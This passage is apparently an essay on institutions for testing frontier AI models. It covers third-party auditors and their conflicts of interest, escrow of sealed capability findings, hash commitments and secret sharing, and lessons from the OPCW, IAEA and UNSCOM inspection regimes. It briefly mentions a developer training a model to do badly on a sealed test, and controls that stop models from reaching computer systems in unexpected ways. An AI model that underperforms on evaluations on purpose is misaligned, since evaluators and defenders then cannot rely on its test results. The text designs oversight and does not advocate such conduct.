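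Hassabis makes a good case for a technically strong tester partly funded by industry. His argument gives weaker support to the authority that the three companies now plan, because he proposed federal oversight and a route to mandatory testing. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and the scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, said even the original proposal needed a "clear and precise roadmap" for becoming mandatory. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

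Amodei prefers a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The plan in his *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to let a qualified third party test models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results.

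The two plans partly overlap. Amodei would accept private evaluators if the government licensed and inspected them, so the new authority could conceivably become one. This may be why Anthropic is helping to build a body without the power its chief executive asked for. The plans differ mainly on whether companies can refuse and who makes the final decision.

A neutral intermediary could leave the power to block releases with the government. But it would benefit greatly from mandatory testing, because a developer could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model from testing.

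### Rules written by the largest companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these companies, but his objection is reasonable. Unlike start-ups and open-source developers, large developers already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out.

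Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most small companies from the cost of testing. The new authority reportedly would not cover Meta or many open-source developers at first either, but its standards could apply to their models if those became capable enough. A company brought in this way would have to follow rules that its strongest competitors had written without it.

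The problem would be worst for a challenger about to overtake the founders. It might have to hand an unreleased model to a body that its three main rivals had created and perhaps paid for. Even if the staff kept every detail secret, the submission date could reveal when the challenger planned to launch. Cooperation on release dates or a slowdown could also raise antitrust questions.

The founders could also set the threshold for testing too high, which would spare small competitors but leave some dangerous models untested. Critics who fear a cartel may therefore want a higher threshold, while critics who fear weak safety rules may want a lower one.

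Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work to reduce these conflicts. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology knowledge of civil rights. This would keep the companies from buying influence over the definitions, but it would require finding funders outside the industry.

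The companies could still control evaluators through access. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a single commitment to several years of both funding and access, including access to models that companies use only internally. This would prevent a company from quietly withdrawing one while still advertising the other.

### The auditors promised for December 31

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. In September, they had signed a voluntary accord with the administration that set no dates. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six.

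Each company also promised to form an internal safety team by the end of December and to announce a timetable for technical controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

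The auditors' job is also vague. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditors will monitor model safety and that the internal controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without testing whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen.

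Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor, and the body that might set auditors' qualifications does not exist yet. The published commitments do not specify who will see the auditors' reports or whether an auditor may warn anyone outside the company. The promise is still useful because outsiders will know when to ask each company whom it hired and on what terms.

### Whether a paid auditor can defy its client

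Suppose an auditor finds, ten days before a launch, that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. The company disputes the finding and wants to launch anyway. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the auditor can refuse to change its opinion but cannot tell anyone else about the finding. If the evidence is on the company's computers, the company can also cut off the auditor's access to it.

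The auditor's income gives it a reason to avoid the dispute altogether. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid agencies to rate their securities, a practice that damaged trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict as Enron's auditor. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

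An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers more direct evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

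The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's effect on novices. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that members of the same profession behave very differently when their clients do not choose them.

US financial law sometimes requires an auditor to act against a client that pays it. If an auditor finds serious illegal conduct at a listed company and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it fails, the auditor must send the SEC its own report. An AI auditor would need a similar duty, or a contractual right, to hold a finding against its client's wishes.

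### What the contract should contain

The payment terms should limit how much money an auditor loses by reporting an unwelcome finding. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If reporting a danger raises the chance of immediate dismissal by 50 percentage points, reporting costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the developer has already paid three years' fees into a fund that the auditor can keep drawing on after dismissal, only the last two years' fees are at risk, and the average cost falls to $2 million.

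The fund could reduce the pressure further by assigning auditors itself from a list of qualified firms, and by paying a second firm to repeat a random sample of tests. The auditor should sell no other services to the developer. Limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would also help, though the limit may be hard to meet because there are so few leading AI companies.

The terms of access should be equally specific. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Their lowest level lets an evaluator do little more than send prompts, while the highest includes access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about it. A contract for capability testing should guarantee at least the middle level, a version of the model without safeguards and several weeks for testing. If the developer provides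 less, the auditor should be free to say so publicly.

Audits of a company's practices can also vary greatly in depth. A January 2026 paper on auditing (Brundage 2026) defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that could detect a developer's attempts to deceive the auditor. Brundage, the corresponding author, leads an institute that promotes such audits and so has an interest in their wider use, but the levels would help readers interpret an auditor's statement. For example, a clean result from a two-week check deserves much less confidence than one from continuous verification.

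The auditor should keep its own dated copy of the first two layers of any finding, the threshold and its seriousness. The method and the most dangerous evidence could stay on the developer's machines. The contract should forbid the developer from deleting this material during a dispute.

The auditor could publish a short statement in the same format for every model. It would state the auditor's level of access, whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold and whether the developer had responded in time. The developer could have seven days to ask the auditor to remove dangerous details or trade secrets, but not the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of capabilities.

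Publication after seven days would be too slow for some defenders. Before testing starts, the contract should name the agencies and companies that the auditor may warn immediately if a model crosses a threshold. These recipients would get only the first two layers. In the hypothetical case, this would give a health agency more than a week's warning before the launch.

Only the independent committee of the developer's board should be able to dismiss the auditor, and only for a stated reason such as a security breach. Listed US companies must already announce a change of financial auditor within four business days, and the departing auditor can publicly dispute the company's account of the change. An AI auditor should have the same right, and its successor should receive its file. Otherwise the developer could dismiss an auditor that found a danger and hire one that didn't know about it.

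The board committee would still belong to the company, and these terms would bind only a developer that agreed to them. The new standards authority could require them of the auditors it certifies, but its founders would be the auditors' clients. Unless a law or an important customer requires the audit, a developer could break the contract, pay damages and release the model on schedule.

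## Escrow and shared custody

In escrow, a third party keeps something sealed and releases it only on agreed conditions. A company could use it to put a finding on record before revealing the finding to anyone. A developer could still break its contract with an auditor and release the model, but it could not take back a record that somebody else already holds. If several trustees each hold part of the key, none of them can open the record alone.

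### Sealed reports that open in pairs

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) applies escrow to information that people are afraid to be the first to reveal. Businesses already use a simple version, in which a software developer deposits its source code with an agent and the customer receives the code if the developer goes bankrupt.

Their main proposal concerns sexual harassment. A victim deposits a complaint, and the escrow agent forwards it only when somebody else deposits a complaint about the same person, so the first accuser doesn't face disbelief and retaliation alone. Depositors don't know whether anyone has deposited before them, so the second accuser could not have copied the first, and investigators can give more weight to similar details in the two complaints.

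The drawback is that many complaints stay sealed. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where one victim in ten would complain openly, using rough guesses from professors and students for the other inputs. Escrow raised the chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly 75% of the sealed complaints were never matched with another. When the rule required three complaints instead of two, 97% stayed sealed. If most victims would have complained openly without escrow, it slightly reduced investigations because some of them sealed their complaints instead.

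Callisto, a non-profit that began with US colleges, built a system of this kind. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how it works:

1. A survivor identifies the perpetrator by something unique, such as a phone number or email address. The survivor's own computer encrypts the account before sending it.
2. Callisto's servers help turn the identifier into a code without learning what it is. The same identifier always produces the same code.
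3. When entries from two different people have the same code, the system reports a match.
4. Each survivor gets a lawyer, who can now decrypt the entry and explain the options. The survivors then decide whether to report.

Before a match, nobody at Callisto can read the accounts, so a subpoena would produce only encrypted data. After a match, the lawyers can read them, but attorney-client privilege applies. Callisto reports that 15% of the entries survivors submitted for matching in a two-year pilot led to a match.

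### Two companies with similar findings

Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model helps novices carry out a dangerous biological task. If it reports this on its own, it may lose customers to rivals that say nothing, so it deposits a sealed finding with the intermediary instead. Three weeks later, a second company deposits a similar one. The match triggers a notice to both companies and to defenders they agreed on in advance, such as a health agency and the firms that make DNA to order. The recipients learn that two developers have crossed a similar threshold, but the notice leaves out the method.

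Neither company now looks uniquely dangerous. Defenders also learn from the match that the capability has spread beyond one developer, and that they therefore have less time to prepare.

The rule works badly when one company is far ahead. If Anthropic had deposited its findings about Claude Mythos in spring 2026 and waited for a match, defenders might not have learned of them until a competitor caught up. The same weakness appeared in the simulation, where professors who had harassed only one student were slightly less likely to face an investigation once escrow existed.

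Deposits therefore need to be opened eventually even if the intermediary finds no match. It could open each one after 30 days, or a week before the model's release if that came sooner. Ayres and Unkovic would also let depositors turn a sealed complaint into an open one. A company with an urgent finding should go directly to defenders, and should not be able to cite a sealed deposit as proof that it acted responsibly. Escrow is useful mainly for findings that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

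Matching would also be harder than it is for Callisto, because two evaluators may describe the same ability in different words, whereas two phone numbers are either the same or different. Companies would have to fill in a common form that recorded the type of danger, the task, the users' skill and the size of the effect. Broad categories on the form would produce false matches, and narrow ones would miss real matches.

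### The cost of a wrong match

Suppose one company's model helps novices grow cells, another's helps experts design proteins, and the form lists both as "biological assistance". Defenders would prepare for a shared danger that does not exist, and might take the next notice less seriously. Each company would also learn something about the other's unreleased product, and nobody could undo that disclosure.

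If the intermediary misses a real match, both findings stay sealed until the time limit. DNA companies lose weeks in which they could have improved their screening. This would usually be the more expensive mistake, but how much more expensive determines when the intermediary should act. It should send a notice when

**pM > (1 − p)F**

Here p is the chance that the two findings describe the same danger, M is the harm from missing a real match, and F is the harm from announcing a false one. If M is 20 times F, the intermediary should send a notice whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. But about 19 in 20 of the matches announced near that threshold would be false, and F would grow as defenders lost patience.

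A reviewer could reduce F by reading both files before anyone else learns of the match. This takes a day or two and exposes the files to one more person. Ayres and Unkovic accept that whoever screens the matches must choose which mistake to risk and will sometimes regret the choice.

A company could also abuse the system by depositing an invented finding to learn whether a rival had a real one. To discourage this, Ayres and Unkovic would stop depositors from withdrawing a complaint for a year or two and expose them to scrutiny if the complaint proved false. An AI intermediary could also require test records with every deposit.

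Even the number of deposits can reveal who made one. Ayres and Unkovic would publish totals only for large institutions, because a professor in a small department might guess who had complained. There are so few leading AI developers that an extra deposit shortly before a launch would point to one company, so annual totals would be safer than monthly ones.

### Proving a date without showing the file

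A depositor may later need to prove what it knew and when. A hash, the short code that could date a report to Gold Eagle, lets it do this without revealing the file. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore published hashes of some of their reports. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling those responsible for the software about the flaw. Readers can then hash the document and check that the result matches the one published in April.

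Such a hash is called a commitment. It works well for a long technical report, because nobody can guess the exact wording, but it fails for a short answer. Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of the sentence "Model X crossed the threshold: yes". A rival can hash that sentence and the version ending in "no", and see which hash matches. Even if the rival also had to guess among 10 models, four types of danger and 30 dates, there would be only 2,400 possibilities, which a laptop could try in less than a second.

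The solution is a salt, a long random number that the evaluator joins to the finding before hashing it:

**commitment = hash(salt, finding)**

If the salt has 256 random bits, the rival would have to try 2²⁵⁶ possible salts for each answer, which no computer can do. The evaluator keeps the salt secret and publishes it with the finding when the embargo ends. The evaluator cannot change "yes" to "no" in the meantime, because it would need another salt that gave the same code with the new answer, and nobody knows how to find one if the hash function is sound.

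A dishonest evaluator could still publish two commitments, one to each answer, and later open whichever suited it. A public ledger would expose this if every test had a number and evaluators had to open every entry. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a ledger for software flaws from which the company never removes a hash.

In the Fable 5 dispute, if Lutnick's letter had included a hash of the government's copy of the report behind its order, Anthropic could have checked it against the hash of its own copy in minutes. A match would have shown that both sides had the same document, but a mismatch would have been less informative because changing a single comma changes the hash.

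### Three trustees out of five

A commitment proves that a file existed but does not preserve it, so the depositor could still delete the only copy. An intermediary can prevent this by storing an encrypted copy, but then somebody has to hold the key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key so that no single trustee can use it.

The method relies on simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different horizontal positions determine a parabola. Callisto uses a line. Each survivor's entry about the same perpetrator contains a different point on it, so one entry reveals nothing and two reveal the key. To require three trustees out of five, the depositor chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. If the secret is 7, the curve might be

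**f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²**

The five trustees receive the values of the curve at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three trustees can reconstruct the curve and find the secret. For example, the first three can calculate it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two trustees cannot find it, because parabolas through their two points can cross the vertical axis anywhere. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that two trustees can learn nothing about the secret from their shares.

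Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of leaking a share while the finding is secret, and a 90% chance of being available when somebody needs to open it. If the trustees act independently, the chance that at least three leak is

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012**

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five leak. Replacing 0.05 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.1 gives a 0.991 chance that at least three are available.

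| Trustees needed | Chance that the secret leaks | Chance that trustees can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Requiring three of five trustees to open the file makes both leaks and failures to open it less likely than relying on a single trustee. Requiring all five almost eliminates leaks, but the file would stay closed about 40% of the times defenders needed it.

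These figures hold only if the trustees fail independently. Suppose three of the five work for the same university, where one break-in or one instruction from management would expose all their shares. If the university has a 5% chance of leaking, the secret does too, and the other two trustees add no protection. A court order can have the same effect on trustees who live in one country. A 2% chance of an order that reaches three of them would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 2.1%. A court could also forbid three trustees from opening a file that defenders urgently needed.

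No more than two trustees should therefore share an employer, funder, computer system or home country. Meeting this condition is much harder than finding five respectable people, because a few foundations fund much of AI safety research. Even well-chosen trustees could all believe the same forged message about an emergency, so each should confirm a request separately.

### How SecureDNA compares secrets

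If two companies add different random numbers, called salts, to identical findings, the codes will differ and the intermediary will miss the match, but if they leave the salts out, anyone can guess what the codes mean. Callisto avoids both problems by using a secret key on separate servers, as does SecureDNA, a free system that checks DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences.

DNA customers often regard their orders as trade secrets. The list is also sensitive, because it could show an attacker which sequences are dangerous and how to avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a way to compare the two without exposing either:

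1. The DNA maker's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each with a random number.
2. Several servers apply their shares of a secret key to the disguised pieces, which they cannot read.
3. The software removes the disguise and combines the results into a code for each piece.
4. A database compares these codes with the codes of known hazards and reports any match.

The published design needs only three of its five key servers. The servers never put the whole key together, and they regularly renew their shares of it, so a thief would have to break into three servers between renewals. They also limit the number of requests, so no one can reconstruct the list by testing every possible sequence.

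Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA that companies had made for customers. It rejected 0.41% of the genes, and every rejected gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. To protect its neutrality, the project took no government money, so no state could end it by withdrawing a grant, as the US government could with the CVE catalogue. Its donors included a US foundation and an anonymous philanthropist in mainland China, and its researchers worked in the United States, Europe, China and Israel.

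*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) later found that the system depends on trust more than its mathematics suggests. It reports that the Swiss foundation behind SecureDNA generates the secret key, creates the certificates on which all the others depend, and releases the software. Baum and colleagues wanted nobody to know the full list of hazards, but Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who does. Someone who controlled the foundation could do far more damage than an attacker who broke into one key server.

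Without breaking the cryptography, Sherman and colleagues also found that the servers could not be sure who was sending them requests. A corrupted server could have exploited this to get around the limits. They rated the risk as low, partly because SecureDNA monitors for unusual activity. A new version of the software fixed the weakness.

A similar system could match coded capability findings without letting the intermediary read the ones that stay unmatched. But a form for AI findings might allow only 2,400 combinations of answers, far fewer than the number of possible DNA sequences. A company that could submit 100 forms a day could try every combination in 24 days and learn everything its rivals had deposited. The system would have to limit each company to a few deposits a year and require evidence with each one.

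SecureDNA cannot screen an order that a DNA synthesis company never submits, and a customer can choose one that does not screen. An AI company could likewise keep its findings out of escrow.

### The Clipper chip and the case against key escrow

The best-known attempt at escrow in computing, the US government's Clipper chip, was introduced in 1993 and found few buyers. It was designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities listen with legal permission, using a key to each chip that the government would hold in escrow. The government planned to split each key between an agency in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, but both answered to the president, so the split gave callers little protection from the government itself.

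The government then promoted other systems that would give it access to encrypted data. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven computer security experts, sets out the objections. Any such system creates a second way to read a message, outside its owner's control. Staff may misuse it for money or under blackmail. A store of keys is worth more to a thief than any one key, and it has to stay secure for years. Without escrow, two callers can destroy their key when they hang up, so nobody can steal it afterward.

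Dividing the keys reduces these risks but does not remove them. Splitting a key in half at least doubles the agents' costs, and somebody has to reassemble it, which creates a new point of attack. The extra complexity also leads to mistakes. Abelson and colleagues point out that the National Security Agency, perhaps the world's most advanced cryptographic organisation, designed the standard behind Clipper, and researchers still found several failures in it.

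The government made matters worse by demanding that escrow agents produce a key within two hours, day or night, without telling the user. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might have sent requests, and escrow staff would have had little time to notice a forged one.

The objections about scale and secret access are much weaker for an escrow of AI findings. It would hold perhaps a few hundred files that companies had chosen to deposit, rather than billions of keys to other people's conversations. Depositors would know when trustees opened their files, so they could object to a mistake.

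The warnings about dishonest staff and attractive targets still apply, because a collection of methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities would be extremely valuable. Speed also remains a problem, because defenders may need a warning within hours, while trustees need time to check that a request is genuine.

The intermediary could reduce this conflict by treating the four layers of a finding differently. It could hold the threshold and the seriousness of the finding itself and release them to defenders quickly, since a mistake would do limited harm. Releasing the evidence could require three trustees to agree and a day's notice to the depositor. The developer and an independent tester should usually keep the method outside escrow, unless there is reason to fear the developer will destroy it. Trustees should delete whatever they hold once defenders have acted and any dispute is over.

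### What cryptography cannot judge

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their commitments prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". An evaluator could invent a result, commit to it with a proper salt, divide the key among five reliable trustees and open the file on the promised day. Every cryptographic check would succeed even though the finding was false. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with instruments that give only a yes-or-no result about a warhead, because they must also check that nobody has substituted a fake.

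A match between two companies' findings is weaker evidence than a match between two harassment complaints. Victims who have never met usually write independently, but AI companies use many of the same tests and sometimes hire the same evaluators. A test that exaggerates a model's abilities could therefore produce the same error at both companies. Someone should check whether the two findings came from different tests before treating a match as confirmation.

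A form also cannot establish how serious a finding is. The two biology trials of February 2026 could both have gone into escrow as measurements of how much models help novices, although their results pointed in different directions. A biologist has to judge what such results mean for the risk of an attack, and often needs another experiment to do so.

A developer might also deposit genuine results but leave out the worst ones. An intermediary could discover this only by comparing the deposits with the developer's internal records or by testing the model.

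People therefore have to do part of the work. Rajan and colleagues criticise a rival design for harassment reports that would let software alone decide when to alert the authorities, because no person would consider whether a claim was false or what the victim wanted. An intermediary for AI findings would need experts to read the deposits that matched or reached their time limit, and to repeat the tests where possible. The experts should also open a random sample of the other deposits, on terms depositors had accepted in advance, to check that companies were reporting honestly. They would need access to the models for most of this work, and developers could still refuse it.

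## International inspectorates that hold state and company secrets

Chemical manufacturers have much less freedom than AI developers to turn inspectors away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member states must declare certain chemicals and factories and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW therefore holds the secrets of rival armies and competing companies. Governments control it jointly, so it is not strictly a neutral intermediary. But it may still be independent of any one government if rival governments can stop each other from taking it over.

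### How the OPCW keeps secrets

Inspectors may visit a factory whose pesticide ingredient could also be used in a chemical weapon. They need to confirm what the factory makes, but the company does not want competitors to learn its production process. Under OPCW (2017), information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general thinks disclosure could cause damage. The supplying state also chooses one of three levels of confidentiality.

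| Level | Harm expected from disclosure | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on inspections, routine correspondence |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, lists of customers |

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must guard it, not who may read it. Every OPCW member state receives the others' declarations, however secret, because it needs them to judge whether everyone is complying. Staff see only what their jobs require, and the OPCW records each time one of them opens a confidential file. The OPCW must also tell a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state's territory.

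The most sensitive material often never goes to The Hague, because inspectors can study a plan at the factory and leave it locked up there. If their equipment picks up unrelated secrets, they may have to clean it or leave parts of it behind. The same arrangement would suit the method used to produce an AI capability finding.

The OPCW can release confidential material to outsiders if the state concerned agrees. Otherwise, one of its governing bodies must decide, and the director-general must still ask for the state's written consent. This procedure suits trade secrets, but an AI developer with the same right could delay a warning to hospitals.

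The OPCW's experience also suggests that states take years to adopt secure systems. By April 21, 2026, only 69 of its 193 members had registered for its secure electronic channel, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received for 2025 had come through it, according to OPCW (2026).

### What happens after a leak

The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the OPCW's director-general to investigate if there is good reason to suspect a breach or a member state alleges one. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A 20-member commission, with four people from each of five regions, considers disputes between a state and the OPCW, but it can normally only mediate and recommend. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret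 this way should not expect compensation from it.

The best-documented test of these rules came in May 2019, when a website published an engineering assessment that conflicted with the OPCW's official report on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which drew on 29 interviews by outside investigators, one inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files after falsely telling them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. Another had kept discussing secret details with staff after leaving the organisation. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

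The evidence about the USB drive is strong, because the investigators examined the drive itself. But the OPCW's deputy head was in charge of the inquiry, and the inquiry's report also defends the official findings on Douma, which the two inspectors disputed. Staff who think their organisation has reached the wrong conclusion need a legitimate way to challenge it. If an AI intermediary wrongly cleared a model and its biologists had nowhere to take their objections, they might send the evidence to a journalist. An outside reviewer allowed to read the files would make that less likely.

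### A machine that answers only yes or no

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has studied how to check a secret object without learning the secret. The IAEA's *Trilateral Statement to the Press* (1996) records that its head met the American and Russian ministers responsible for nuclear energy on September 17, 1996, to discuss inspecting material from nuclear weapons. The two countries wanted to show that they had permanently given up some of their plutonium. But they could not let inspectors learn how to build a weapon, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states build one.

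The agency's project leader, Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recalls that the team first looked for an instrument that could not pick up any secrets. It found none, so it put ordinary, revealing instruments behind an "information barrier". Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, explain how a measurement would work:

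1. The host country puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber.
2. Detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays that come from it.
3. Computers behind the barrier check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons, and whether there is more plutonium than an agreed minimum.
4. The inspector sees only yes or no.

The computers have no hard drives. If anyone tries to break in during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power, which erases the data.

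Keeping the secret was easier than giving inspectors an answer they could believe. An inspector who sees only a "yes" cannot tell whether the host has rigged the machine to give that answer. Inspectors could therefore run it in an open mode, with unclassified plutonium and every reading visible. The designers kept the security controls separate from the detectors so that the detectors could not behave differently during a secret measurement. However, the unclassified plutonium might be very different from the secret items. Two American prototypes also had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see the diagnostic information they needed.

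The three parties decided to check only whether an object contained enough weapons-grade plutonium, so even a correct "yes" would not have proved that the object was part of a warhead.

They ended the project in 2002 without putting the system into use. Their working group had found no technical obstacle, and Shea writes that Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model contract for inspections by November 2001. He blames the Bush and Putin administrations for stopping it. Shea has a stake in the project's reputation, but the prototypes support his view that politics was the larger obstacle.

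### A sealed test for an AI model

The AI equivalent would be a computer that neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled. The developer would load its model, the evaluator would load secret questions, and the machine would show only whether the score crossed an agreed threshold. It would also have to confirm that the safeguards were off and that this was the model the developer planned to release, which a hash could establish. Foreign governments could then learn that a model was dangerous without seeing the model, the questions or the answers.

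The parties would have to fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, a rival could repeat the test with different thresholds and halve the range of possible scores each time. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to find the exact whole-number score on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

To trust the result, the developer would need to know that the machine could not copy its model, and the evaluator that nobody had trained the model to do badly on the test, a problem that does not arise with plutonium. Both could calibrate the machine with open models whose scores they already knew, but those models are often weaker than the one under test, much as the unclassified plutonium differed from the secret items.

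Foreign governments would have to trust questions they could not read. To address this, several rival states could each write a set of questions, and each set would produce a separate yes or no. If the American set produced a "yes" and the Chinese set a "no", experts would know to look more closely.

Some evaluations could not take place behind a barrier. In a human uplift study, for example, novices have to read the model's dangerous advice to follow it. A sealed test would therefore best suit automated cyber and biology questions, and its result would still mean little until governments agreed on a threshold for dangerous capability.

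### American spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent it many of its experts. The security services that protected Saddam Hussein also hid Iraq's weapons programmes, so the inspectors wanted intelligence on those services too.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather information on those services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration admitted that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the services' coded radio messages. It reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about banned weapons and kept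 the rest.

In March *The Washington Post* reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not requested. The newspaper said that from 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had hidden antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the UN secretary-general and both of UNSCOM's heads denied knowing about this. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. The first operation is well established, but the evidence for the second comes from unnamed officials and documents.

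Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, so the newspaper reports did not end the inspections. But they gave Iraq a good argument against readmitting UNSCOM, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. The UN replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC. Governments could still give the inspectors intelligence but could not expect any in return.

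An international AI tester would probably also borrow staff and equipment, because national institutes employ many of the people who know how to test for these dangers. An official on loan from an intelligence agency might learn how to bring out a foreign model's ability to attack networks and then use the method after going home. Employing testers directly would reduce this risk. Member states should also be able to examine one another's testing machines for hidden ways to copy data. UNSCOM apparently did not check its camera system thoroughly enough for these.

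### The dismissal of the OPCW's director-general

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In May 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, to last until May 2005. In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, accused him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale, among other failings, and asked the executive council to call for his resignation. The motion failed, with only 17 members voting for it. The United States then requested a special meeting of all the member states, which dismissed him on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him.

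Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed in office. He has also said it opposed his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there shortly before the American invasion.

He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between international organisations and their staff. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, ruled the dismissal unlawful because the stated reasons were extremely vague and no independent body had heard his defence. The tribunal warned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could dismiss a director-general whenever they liked. It did not decide whether the American accusations were true.

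The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary for the rest of his term, along with €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then another director-general had replaced him, so the United States still got the result it wanted.

A fixed term gives the head of an AI intermediary little protection if a court can enforce it only a year later. The head should stay in office until an independent panel has heard the charges, unless there is an immediate security risk. The intermediary would also need enough savings to operate for perhaps a year without its largest contributor. Otherwise, other members might agree to remove the head to keep that contributor's funding.

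### Iran's accusations against the atomic agency

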